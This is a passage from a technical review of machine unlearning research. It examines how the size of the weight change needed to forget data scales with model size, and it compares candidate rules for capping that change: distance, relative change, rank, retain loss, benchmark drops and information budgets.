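Alon and Dar (2025) made the biggest comparison, with 64,656 unlearning runs, in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* They built two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, at 21 widths, and a simple three-layer network at 13. The widest ResNets had the usual width, and the others were narrower. Each network had to forget 200 to 1,000 of its training pictures.

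A setting that suits one width may fail at another, so they searched for the best settings of five unlearning methods at every width. The search minimized

$$S = (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{goal}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{util}},$$

where $S_{\text{util}}$ is the rise in error on held-out pictures and $\lambda$ sets how much that rise counts. The other term depended on the purpose of the unlearning. For privacy, it was the gap between the loss on the forgotten pictures and the loss on unseen pictures of the same classes, since an attacker can use such a gap to tell which pictures the network once trained on. For removing a bias, it rewarded wrong answers on the forgotten pictures.

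Networks wide enough to fit at least 99.9% of their training pictures usually came much closer to either goal, with a reasonable loss of accuracy. Networks too narrow to fit 90% of the pictures gained little. Some narrow networks looked private after unlearning, but they had looked private before it too, because they had memorized so little. The main exception was a method that trains only on the retain set. It failed to remove biases, a failure that matters most in wide networks because they memorize the biased examples.

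Alon and Dar then looked at where unlearning had changed the network's predictions. They took 300 flat slices through the space of possible images, each passing through three training images, one of them forgotten. On each slice, they compared predictions before and after unlearning at 2,500 points. Wide networks were usually better at changing predictions close to the forgotten images without changing the others.

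This result suggests that a wide network may be able to forget as much as a narrow one with less change to its other predictions, which would make a limit on behaviour easier to meet. It is not direct evidence about a limit on weights, because a local change in predictions can come from a large or small change in the weights. It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models, because the advantage appeared in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. A language model can fit a small fine-tuning set that closely, but not all of its pre-training text.

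Local change is less desirable when the forget set doesn't cover everything the developer wants removed. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained GPT-2 models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. The training data also included questions and answers about only half of the people. The models learned to complete nearly all the biographies, and they correctly answered about 80% of the questions about the other half, so they could use the biographies to answer questions.

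The researchers then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer, for some of these people. They trained only on the questions and answers, not on the biographies. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on the target questions below 20%. The model retained more of the biographies it had seen more often, and its score for completing them stayed about 20 points higher for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often as the others.

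The gap between the two abilities grew with model size. After gradient ascent or SimNPO (a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities), the larger models lost the answers but kept more of the matching biographies. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that information is harder to erase completely from larger models. Training the model to answer "I don't know" barely affected the biographies, where scores never fell below 98%.

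These results are consistent with those for image classifiers. The forget loss in this experiment depends only on the answers to questions, so a model with spare capacity can minimize it by changing those answers and little else, just as a wide classifier can change its predictions around a few pictures. This is what a developer wants if the forget set contains everything the model should forget, but it is a failure if the forget set is only a sample of that. A tight change limit would make the failure more likely, because it favours edits that change the tested answers and leave the rest of what the model should forget in place.

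### Larger models often keep more of their ability

A model's size affects what it has to forget as well as how it forgets. Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on the invented authors in TOFU. Before any unlearning, they scored how well each model repeated an answer to the original question and how well it gave that answer when the question was reworded. They fitted a curve $CN^{a}$ to each score, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $a$ was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the reworded ones. A model with ten times as many parameters would therefore score about 86% higher on the original questions and 29% higher on the reworded ones, although the score on the original questions was already close to its maximum at 7 billion.

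They next removed a tenth of the authors with SimNPO and with their own method, margin self-correction (MASC). MASC compares the logit of each token in a forget-set answer with the logits of the model's most likely alternatives, and lowers the token's logit only while it dominates the others. A KL penalty helps preserve the model's behavior on the retain set. Training stops when few enough tokens dominate in a sample of 8 to 16 forget-set texts.

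After unlearning, models of every size had forgotten to a similar degree, although the larger ones had started with more to forget. The larger models also scored higher on the retained authors. With MASC, forgetting is similar partly because every model trains until it meets the same condition. SimNPO has no such stopping condition and gave the same pattern, which makes the finding more convincing.

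The higher retained scores are harder to interpret because larger models tend to score higher anyway. A fairer measure is the unlearned model's score as a share of the score of a retrained model of the same size. *Distance Is Not Enough*, by Chen and colleagues, gives the results needed to calculate this share for Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, averaged over three sizes of forget set from TOFU. Extraction strength is lower when less of the target text remains.

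| Method | Share of retrained utility, 1B | Share, 3B | Extraction strength, 1B | Extraction strength, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 33% | 58% | 0.086 | 0.120 |
| Gradient difference | 84% | 89% | 0.123 | 0.195 |
| NPO | 82% | 101% | 0.126 | 0.082 |
| RMU | 94% | 101% | 0.105 | 0.054 |
| Selective pruning | 82% | 90% | 0.124 | 0.187 |
| FRP | 64% | 76% | 0.055 | 0.068 |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, kept a greater share of its utility with all six methods. With four of them it also forgot less, so part of its advantage may come from a weaker edit. With the other two, NPO and RMU, it both forgot more and kept more of its utility.

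Models that handle images as well as text don't show the same advantage. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, fine-tuned six such models on questions about 60 invented people, then unlearned five of the people. They tried seven methods, some in several versions. They tested whether the models could give a person's attributes, identify who a document or picture belonged to, and combine clues about related people. The table gives results for one method, MMUnlearner, in the version that edits only weights in the language part of the model. The numbers are percentages of correct answers. Before unlearning, each of the three Qwen models correctly answered 98.6% of the questions about the five people's attributes.

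| Model | Attributes of forgotten people | Combining clues about forgotten people | Attributes of retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 40.0 | 46.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 44.8 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 14.3 | 33.3 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 42.4 | 13.3 | 94.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 42.4 | 31.1 | 94.6 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that size changes the balance between forgetting and retained ability, but not in the same direction for every architecture. The Qwen results don't rule out an advantage for larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model forgot nearly as many attributes as the 2-billion one and kept far more about the other people. The largest model forgot much more but also lost much more of what it should have kept, so in effect it received a stronger edit, and how it would have done with a weaker one is unknown. The LLaVA comparison is cleaner because the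 two models match on attributes. The larger one was worse at forgetting what the clues referred to, but the percentages imply that there were only 45 such questions, all about the same five people. The smaller model answered 6 of them and the larger answered 14.

Architecture made at least as much difference as size. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.2-Vision (11 billion parameters) and the larger LLaVA model had similar scores on the forgotten people's attributes, 58.1% and 54.8%, but on the retained people Llama scored 90.5% and LLaVA 66.5%. The number of people to forget had a more consistent effect than architecture or size. In 16 of 20 comparisons, the models answered a larger share of the questions about the forgotten people when the researchers removed five people instead of one.

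### How far the weights moved in two Llama models

Alon and Dar, Krishnan's team, Di Gennaro's team and Sun's team don't report weight distances. Chen and colleagues report one for each of their Llama models. They make no claim about how distance grows with model size, so the ratios below are calculated from their figures. The last column gives separate ratios for forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU.

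| Method | Average distance, 1B | Average distance, 3B | Ratio | Ratio by forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 1.363 | 1.56 | 1.60, 1.57, 1.56 |
| Gradient difference | 0.569 | 0.937 | 1.65 | 1.60, 1.70, 1.63 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 1.506 | 2.01 | 2.92, 2.47, 2.40 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 1.488 | 1.93 | 3.09, 3.03, 2.44 |
| Retrained model | 3.00 | 5.01 | 1.67 | 1.71, 1.68, 1.62 |

If every weight moved equally far in both models, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of weights. The FRAG score in the same paper covers the attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 0.97 billion weights in the smaller model and 2.82 billion in the larger. The square root of that ratio is 1.70. (The paper doesn't say which layers its distances cover. Counting the word embeddings too would lower the figure to 1.61.)

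By the published averages, all four unlearning methods come fairly close to this, with ratios from about 1.6 to 2.0. But the averages for NPO and RMU in the larger model don't match the paper's figures for the separate forget sets, which average 1.87 for NPO and 2.08 for RMU. Using those figures raises their ratios to about 2.5 and 2.7. So gradient ascent and gradient difference moved each weight about as far in both models, by roughly 0.00002 to 0.00003, while NPO and RMU seem to have moved each weight further in the larger one.

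The models did not forget equally, so these results don't show that the required change grows with $\sqrt{N}$ or faster. The larger model retained more of the target text after gradient ascent and gradient difference, and might have needed a larger change to forget as much as the smaller model. After NPO and RMU it retained less, so a smaller change might have been enough.

The settings are another reason for doubt. The paper reports running the baselines with one random seed and the default settings of OpenUnlearning, a shared collection of unlearning code. That implies the same learning rate and number of passes at both sizes, though the paper doesn't list them. With fixed settings, Adam would make the distance grow with $\sqrt{N}$ whether or not the larger model needed a larger change. Fixed settings could also produce the ratios above 1.7 if successive steps pointed in more similar directions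 in the larger model.

The weights also moved farther when the forget set was larger. In the smaller model, gradient ascent moved them by 0.361 to remove 1% of TOFU and by 1.311 to remove 10%. A larger forget set may require more change, but with a fixed number of passes it also means more training steps, which lengthen the path the weights take regardless of how much change is required.

For pruning, the change grows with model size almost entirely because more weights are set to zero. FRP set 3% of the feed-forward weights to zero in both models, which moved the smaller model by 111.5 and the larger by 182.2, a ratio of 1.63. If the weights in both models are about the same size, the ratio should be close to the square root of the ratio of their feed-forward weight counts, which is 1.62. The growth therefore doesn't show how much pruning each model needed.

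The distances to the retrained models seem more relevant when the aim is to remove data. They also grew by about 1.7, but they hardly depend on how much data was missing. For the smaller model, the distance was 2.78 when the retrained model lacked 1% of the authors and 3.26 when it lacked 10%. If the missing data caused most of the distance, leaving out ten times as much should have increased it more. Most of the distance probably comes from two training runs ending at different weights, as they do even on nearly identical data.

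Moving further did not consistently make the larger models more robust. After more training on the retain set alone, extraction strength rose less in the larger model than in the smaller one, both with NPO (0.026 compared with 0.089) and with RMU (0.068 compared with 0.307). When the attacker also had the forget set, it rose slightly less in the larger model with NPO (0.198 compared with 0.205) but more with RMU (0.700 compared with 0.637). The attack used the same learning rate at both sizes, which may make it stronger in the wider model, so even this comparison isn't quite fair.

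Distances can differ between model families for reasons that have little to do with the number of weights. FRP zeroed the same share of the feed-forward weights in Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it moved Zephyr's weights by 49.9 and Qwen's by 443.4. Twice as many weights would account for a factor of only about 1.4. The rest must come from the weights' magnitude, so the pruned weights in Qwen must be at least six times as large as those in Zephyr. A limit on absolute distance that suits one family could be far too loose or too strict for another, even if both models had the same $N$, and using relative change avoids this problem.

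### Fewer directions do not mean a shorter distance

Older research on fine-tuning gives a reason to expect that larger models need less change. A developer can restrict fine-tuning to $d$ random directions by writing the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P u,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $u$ is a list of $d$ numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that reaches a chosen standard, usually 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached that standard on a paraphrase test by adjusting only about 200 numbers in RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters. They also found that larger pre-trained models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. Their result helped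 to motivate LoRA.

A low intrinsic dimension suggests that many different edits would solve the task, since a few random directions are enough to reach one. It doesn't limit how long the edit is, and restricting an edit to random directions makes it longer. The shortest edit that raises the loss on the forget set by a small fixed amount follows the gradient. Only about $\sqrt{d/N}$ of the gradient's length lies within $d$ random directions, so the shortest edit within them has to be about $\sqrt{N/d}$ times as long. That factor is about 1,200 when $N$ is 300 million and $d$ is 200, and it grows as $N$ rises or $d$ falls.

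The findings also concern learning a task, and may not apply to forgetting. Changing a model along a few directions may be enough to stop it giving certain answers, just as it may be enough to teach it a format. Removing knowledge so that it doesn't return is a stricter goal, and none of the work discussed here measured an intrinsic dimension for it.

Researchers have also tested whether larger models lose less of what they know when they learn something new, a loss called catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger pre-trained image classifiers and language models were more resistant to it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, later found that among language models with 1 to 7 billion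 parameters, the larger ones lost more. They suggest this may be because the larger models started with higher scores. Shenfeld's team saw a substantial loss at all three sizes they tested.

If larger models do resist accidental forgetting, the abilities they are meant to keep would survive unlearning better, as the TOFU results suggest. But the same resistance might also protect the unwanted knowledge, as it seems to have done for the biographies.

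### The missing experiment

To find out how a limit should vary with size, researchers would have to measure the smallest edit that is good enough at each size. For a model with $N$ parameters, that edit has a length of

$$d^*(N) = \min_{\theta}\, \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(\theta) \leq a, \quad U(\theta) \geq b\, U_R, \quad E_{\text{after}}(\theta) \leq c .$$

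Here $E$ is how much of the target remains, $U$ is utility, $U_R$ is the utility of the retrained model of the same size, and $E_{\text{after}}$ is how much of the target remains after an attempt at relearning. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ have to stay the same at every size. A researcher can estimate $d^*$ by running a method at many strengths, discarding the models that fail a condition, and recording the shortest edit among the rest. This is an upper estimate because nobody can search every possible edit, and a better method could find a shorter one.

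Existing studies contain parts of this design. Alon and Dar tuned each method for each width but did not report weight distance. MASC uses a stopping rule that holds one kind of forgetting roughly equal across sizes, but it does not include a relearning test. Chen's team measured distance, utility and relearning, but compared RMU with FRP at matched utility only in the 1-billion-parameter model. Repeating that comparison in a 3-billion-parameter model would be a first step that needs little compute.

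In a full study, researchers would also have to decide what to hold equal before unlearning. Models of different sizes that train on the same text for the same time don't memorize it equally well. Researchers could stop training each model at the same level of memorization, which isolates the effect of size, or train them all for the same time, which is closer to what developers do. The relearning attack also needs tuning at each size, since the same learning rate may be effective against a large model but harmless to a small one.

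The experiments also need to cover a wide range of sizes. From 1 to 3 billion parameters, $\sqrt{N}$ grows by a factor of only 1.7. In the smaller Llama model, gradient ascent moved the weights 1.5 times as far as gradient difference did, so a difference between methods could easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. The Qwen2.5 family runs from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, over which $\sqrt{N}$ grows twelvefold. That should be enough to distinguish a required distance that stays constant from one that grows with $\sqrt{N}$, even with noisy measurements. So far, nearly all the models in these comparisons have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest has 14 billion.

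## Possible rules for a limit and what would justify each

Nobody has measured the smallest edit that works at each model size, so a developer who wants a limit has to justify it in some other way. The rules below limit how far the weights move, how many weights change, how much retained abilities are affected, or how much information is removed. Some come from published methods, while others are only proposals.

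A cap also needs a way to enforce it. The strictest is projection, which pulls the weights back after any step that takes them too far. If the limit is $R$ and the weights have passed it, the developer sets

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + R\,\frac{\theta - \theta_0}{\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_2}.$$

Projection with a limit of 0.875 shrinks an edit of length 1.25 to 70% of its size. A penalty adds a term such as $c\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_2^2$ to the loss, which discourages distance from the original weights without setting a maximum. Block and colleagues adjust such a penalty as unlearning proceeds, to make the edits more conservative. Early stopping ends the run when a measurement reaches a threshold, and a mask freezes chosen weights. Projection and penalties need the original weights at every step, which means storing another 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion 16-bit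 parameters.

### A fixed distance, or one that grows with the model

The simplest rule sets the same maximum weight distance for every model. People have tested and used the original model, so it is cautious to keep the unlearned one near it. The theory for strongly convex losses gives this rule some support, because its bound on the distance to the retrained model doesn't include $N$.

Suppose a developer settles on 0.875 for a model with 1 billion parameters, which is how far gradient ascent moved the smaller Llama model on average. Spread evenly, that is 0.000028 per weight. If the developer keeps the limit at 0.875 for a model with 70 billion parameters, each weight can move by only 0.0000033. If the limit grows with $\sqrt{N}$ instead, it rises to 7.3 and each weight can still move by 0.000028. (Spread perfectly evenly, neither edit would survive rounding to bfloat16, but the higher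 limit leaves more room for some weights to move far enough.)

The $\sqrt{N}$ rule assumes that a weight in a large model should be allowed to change as much as a weight in a small one. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual optimizer, AdamW (a variant of Adam), without its running averages and weight decay, takes the steepest possible step when the size of an update is measured by the largest change to any single weight. A developer who always uses the same learning rate $\eta$ and number of steps $T$ is therefore already following this rule, with a limit of about $\eta T$ per weight.

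The weakness of this rule is that equal changes to single weights can add up to a larger effect in a wider layer. Choi and colleagues propose an update that controls the spectral norm instead. They write the gradient of a weight matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold the output and input directions along which it acts and $\Sigma$ holds its strength in each. The update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, U V^{\top},$$

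which keeps the directions and makes the strengths equal. Each step then has a spectral norm of exactly $\eta$, so $T$ steps can't exceed $\eta T$.

Calculating this exactly takes too long for a language model, so Choi and colleagues tested three approximations on TOFU with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The best, SOAP, matched or beat AdamW's overall score with every forget loss. When the larger model forgot 5% of TOFU's authors with gradient difference, its utility score was 0.55 with SOAP and 0.36 with AdamW. But Muon, which approximates $UV^{\top}$ most directly, did slightly worse than AdamW when the smaller model used RMU. These results support treating each matrix as a whole more than using the spectral norm as a unit. Choi and colleagues also observe that the best learning rate depends on the size of the forget set, the size of the model and the unlearning objective.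 A fixed $\eta T$ chosen on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

### A fixed relative change per layer

A relative cap takes its scale from the weights themselves, so it can suit model families whose weights differ in size. The figure of 1% has a precedent in image classification. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Unlearn*, used it in a baseline method called RAWP, which updates each layer by

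$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell + \gamma\, \lVert W_\ell \rVert_F\, D_\ell .$$

Here $D_\ell$ is a direction of length 1 that raises the loss on the forget set, and $\gamma$ is 0.01. RAWP repeats the step until the network misclassifies every image in the forget set or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The 1% is therefore the size of one step, and the total change has no cap. Ten steps in the same direction would change a layer by about 10%.

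Cha and colleagues also varied $\gamma$. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the original network scored 92.6% and guessing scores 10%.

| $\gamma$ | 16 images forgotten | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 39.2 | 14.3 |
| 0.005 | 75.8 | 51.8 | 27.2 | 13.1 |
| 0.01 | 63.1 | 35.5 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Smaller steps did less damage, but when the network had to forget 256 images, even steps of 0.1% ruined it. The goal was demanding, since a retrained network would still have classified many of those images correctly. The experiment still shows that a small $\gamma$ does little to prevent damage if the number of steps is unlimited. To cap the total change, a developer would have to compare each layer with its original weights and project it back whenever it exceeded the cap.

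A restriction on the weights can also prevent the edit from working. The method that Cha and colleagues recommend penalizes the squared change in each weight, but less so if the weight matters to the forget set. This preserved accuracy on other images when the aim was to make the network misclassify certain ones. But when they tried to correct the network's errors on 64 photographs, it got only 11% of them right with the penalty, compared with 95% without it. They suspect that the weights that matter to a large forget set make up much of the network. If so, a limit that suits ten deletions may be too tight for a thousand, whatever the model's size.

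A cap on each step can be justified separately, by the accuracy of the approximation used to compute the step. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses Newton steps to move towards the model that best fits the retained data. These steps rely on a quadratic approximation of the loss, so the method limits each one to a trust region, a distance within which the approximation should be accurate. If the loss doesn't fall roughly as predicted, the method rejects the step and shrinks the region. The cap is therefore tied to a measurable error, but the weights can still move as far in total as the retained data requires.

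The next table applies the relative rule and a spectral cap to the 70-billion-parameter example. It assumes the small model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, and the large one has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, close to the shapes of Llama models of those sizes. It also assumes the size of a typical weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so weights in the large model are half as large.

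| Rule, set so that the 1B model may move by 0.875 | Distance allowed at 70B | Per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight distance | 0.875 | 0.0000033 |
| Fixed spectral norm for each matrix, rank-one edits | 2.0 | 0.0000074 |
| Fixed relative change | 3.7 | 0.000014 |
| Distance growing with $\sqrt{N}$ | 7.3 | 0.000028 |

All four rules give the same limit for the small model, but their limits for the large one differ by a factor of eight. A developer who has tuned a limit on a small model still has to choose among the rules.

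### A cap on the share or rank of the weights changed

Capping the number of weights that change rests on a different idea, that changing few weights leaves most of a model's abilities intact. In *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) explicitly aim to add noise to as few of an image classifier's weights as possible before training it on the remaining data. One version of their method perturbs the weights the network is most sensitive to, and the other picks weights at random. Restricting the edit to the last few layers left accuracy on the deleted images clearly higher, so changing a small share of the weights may not be enough if they are in the wrong place. Their count of changed weights includes only those given noise, although the later training can change others.

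*MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) suggests a much larger minimum. It covers nine datasets of images, text, speech and video, and reports that existing methods stopped working when less than half of the parameters were trainable. This can't be a general rule, because FRP removed most of TOFU's forget set from a Llama model by zeroing 3% of its feed-forward weights, though with some loss of utility. Also, trainable parameters are only those a method is allowed to change, and the methods may have substantially changed far fewer than half.

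If a rule caps the share of weights that unlearning may change, more weights can change in a larger model. A cap on the rank of the edit to each weight matrix becomes stricter, relative to the size of the matrix, as the model gets wider. A rank-16 edit to an $n \times n$ matrix has $32n$ adjustable numbers, compared with $n^2$ weights in the matrix, so the adjustable numbers equal 3.1% of the weights at a width of 1,024 and 0.4% at 8,192. Neither cap limits how large the changes to individual weights can be.

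A mask can also set the share by itself. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) treats unlearning as minimizing a forget loss $U$ without worsening a measure $C$ of the damage to retained data. Like Sondej and colleagues' disruption mask, it changes only the weights whose gradients for $U$ and $C$ have the same sign. At the best point that respects the constraint,

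$$\nabla U = -\lambda\, \nabla C \quad \text{for some } \lambda \geq 0,$$

so if $\lambda$ is positive, the two gradients have opposite signs for every weight where they aren't zero. The mask then freezes everything and the edit stops. In the paper's experiments, the number of unfrozen weights did fall as unlearning went on. This is a better-founded stopping point than an arbitrary percentage, because it comes from the conflict between forgetting and retaining. But the mask can also close before the model has forgotten enough, and it protects only what $C$ measures.

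### A cap on the loss or KL divergence for retained text

If the worry is damage to other abilities, a developer can cap that damage directly. The ordinary sum of a forget loss and a weighted retain loss doesn't do this. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, point out that no fixed weight on the retain loss tells the developer how much worse the model will get. They also see no need to keep lowering the retain loss, because the original model already does well on that text. Their method therefore minimizes the forget loss subject to

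$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \;\leq\; (1+\alpha)\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0),$$

where the developer chooses $\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ is a tolerance, whereas the $\alpha$ in the ordinary sum is a weight.) If the original loss is 2.0 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the cap is 2.1.

To enforce the cap, the method gives the retain loss a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + s\,(L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - 2.1)\big).$$

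With $s = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a retain loss of 2.2 raises $\lambda$ to 2, so the next steps protect the retained text more. A loss of 2.0 lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so the next step can concentrate on forgetting. The original model always satisfies the constraint, so a solution exists, although it might involve very little forgetting. The procedure's theory assumes convex losses, and Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that it may not strictly hold for a network's weights. A developer should therefore measure the final loss and return to an earlier version if the loss exceeds the cap.

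This limit depends only mildly on model size. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so the same $\alpha$ allows a smaller rise. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the loss may rise by 0.125 for a model that starts at 2.5 and by 0.09 for one that starts at 1.8. A cap on KL divergence avoids this difference, and of the available measures, output KL has best predicted lost abilities, at least in fine-tuning.

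A developer can also fix how much the model must forget and make the change as small as possible. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PTP-U. (This Chen team is separate from the two mentioned earlier.) For each fact, the method compares the answer's probability after a question about that fact with its probability after a similar question about something else. Unlearning must at least halve the advantage of the first question, averaged per token. Subject to this, PTP-U minimizes the KL divergence from the original model on other text.

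PTP-U first edits the weights until the model meets every forgetting threshold. A recovery stage then trains the model to behave more like the original, accepting a step only if the KL divergence from the original falls and the thresholds still hold. The results below are for hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, where random guessing scores 25%. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 60.0% on these questions and scored 68.4% on MMLU.

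| Version | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Without the recovery stage | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| Full method | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| Recovery without the forgetting thresholds | 44.6 | 64.8 |

Recovery restored 5.9 points on MMLU with no loss of measured forgetting, so more than half of the original drop was unnecessary for passing the hazard test. This supports choosing the smallest behavioural change that meets a standard, without fixing its size in advance. When the researchers then trained the models further on harmless text, the model recovered with thresholds in place retained 70% of its forgetting, compared with 48% for the model recovered without them. That comparison doesn't show whether the recovery stage itself makes forgotten knowledge easier to bring back. The thresholds also cover only sampled facts and questions, and Chen and colleagues concede that the knowledge may still be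 accessible in ways they didn't test.

### A cap on benchmark losses

The main argument for capping drops in benchmark scores is that users care about a model's abilities rather than KL divergence. In an online discussion of unlearning benchmarks, one participant suggested running many unrelated tests and accepting a method only if each score changed by less than a small amount, such as 0.1%. Another suggestion was to make a model unlearn each of MMLU's 57 subjects in turn and check that it retains the others.

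Checking every benchmark separately prevents a gain in one subject from hiding a loss in another, but a 0.1% limit is too strict for most tests because it equals just one answer in 1,000. Suppose a harmless edit changes the result on 20 of 1,000 questions at random, with gains and losses equally likely. The edit would fail the test about 40% of the time even if the limit applied only to losses, and it would almost certainly fail at least one of 57 such tests. A workable cap would have to allow for this noise, for instance by rejecting an edit only when the loss is larger than chance would explain.

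Loss on ordinary text suits a tight threshold better because it registers small changes in probability at every token. Sondej and Yang stop unlearning when the loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%. This makes methods easier to compare, since each is allowed the same damage and the best is the one that makes the model forget the most within that limit. But loss on Wikipedia text as a whole is a poor measure of damage to the material closest to the target.

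Caps on the drop in benchmark score also need adjusting for model size. A small model that scores 26% on a four-choice test is only one point above guessing, so a one-point cap would let it lose all its measured knowledge of the subject. The same cap would protect nearly all the measured knowledge of a large model that scores 80%. A developer can correct for this by capping the loss as a percentage of the model's score above guessing. In these examples, a 2% cap would allow a drop of 0.02 points for the small model, which is too small to detect, and 1.1 points for the large one.

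### A distance taken from retrained models

When the aim is to remove data, the limit can be based on how far a model retrained without that data differs from the original, which gives it a justification the other weight rules lack. A developer could train two small models, one with the forget set and one without it, measure the distance between their weights, and scale it up for a larger model. However, that distance may mostly reflect chance, since in the Llama comparison it hardly depended on how much data was missing.

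Cheng and Amiri reject closeness to a retrained model as a standard. They argue that an unlearned model can work well with weights very different from a retrained model's, and that models trained on different data can have matching weights. These are good objections to comparing weights. They also object that a retrained model may still do well on the deleted data, but that is a problem only for someone who wants the model to fail on that data.

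A behavioural version avoids the objections about weights. The developer would measure how much the two small models differ in their answers to forget-set prompts, then aim to change the large model's answers by a similar amount. But a large model memorizes more than a small one, so the small pair would probably underestimate the change needed.

### A budget set by the information in the forget set

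An information budget would tie the limit to how much the model stored about the forget set. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure this by compression. A text has a shorter description if the model can help to predict it, and the number of bits saved, beyond what a reference model would save, is the amount memorized. For unlearning, the natural reference is the retrained model, which gives

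$$B = \sum_{x \in F} \log_2 \frac{p_0(x)}{p_R(x)},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to a text. If these are $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-500}$, the original model has stored 400 bits about that text. With 20,000 such texts, $B$ is 8 million bits, or one megabyte.

A developer needs an estimate of capacity to convert bits into weights. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training. At 3.6 bits each, 8 million bits would fill about 2.2 million parameters, which is 0.22% of a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.003% of a 70-billion-parameter one. This is the only candidate rule under which the permitted share of weights shrinks in inverse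 proportion to model size.

The estimate of capacity varies across studies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter on random data with another family of Transformers. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the same forget set would fill about 10 million parameters. The capacities that Morris and colleagues list also come from models with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying them to a model with 70 billion is a long extrapolation.

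A more basic problem is that capacity doesn't show where a model stores knowledge. Capacity is the total amount the model can store divided by its number of parameters, and no particular group of weights has to hold a particular text. If the 8 million bits of the forget set were spread evenly over a billion weights, any 2.2 million weights would hold 0.22% of it, so changing only those weights would leave nearly all of it in place. Knowledge is probably less evenly spread than this, but a developer can't work out how much less from the capacity figure.

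A cap on the number of weights changed doesn't limit distance either. Setting 2.2 million weights of size 0.02 to zero moves the model by about 30 at any $N$, far more than 0.875.

The budget could instead determine the rank of a LoRA edit. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of 2.00 bits per adapter parameter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and notes that the true figure may be higher. At that capacity, 8 million bits would need 4 million adapter parameters, or about rank 5 on a hundred matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. But capacity measures how much information an adapter can add, and removing information can take far fewer bits. For example, an instruction to set a whole matrix to zero is only a few words long, but it destroys everything the matrix stored.

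### Whether to limit the weights at all

If only results matter, there is a strong case against limiting how much the weights change. The developer wants a model that has forgotten the target and kept everything else, and can test for both. Cheng and Amiri recommend judging unlearning by accuracy on the deleted, retained and test data, by the time it takes, and by whether an attacker can tell that the deleted examples were in the training set. None of these measures requires knowing how far the weights moved. That distance can be a poor guide to behaviour, and limiting it would rule out robust methods such as UNDO.

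One reason to limit how much the weights change is that a model has more abilities than anyone can list, so tests can't cover them all. A developer who tries hundreds of settings will also tend to choose one that happens to do well on the chosen benchmarks. A weight limit applies to every change in the model, including those that no benchmark detects. If the changes to all the layers are small enough in spectral norm, one can bound how much the output changes for every input of ordinary size.

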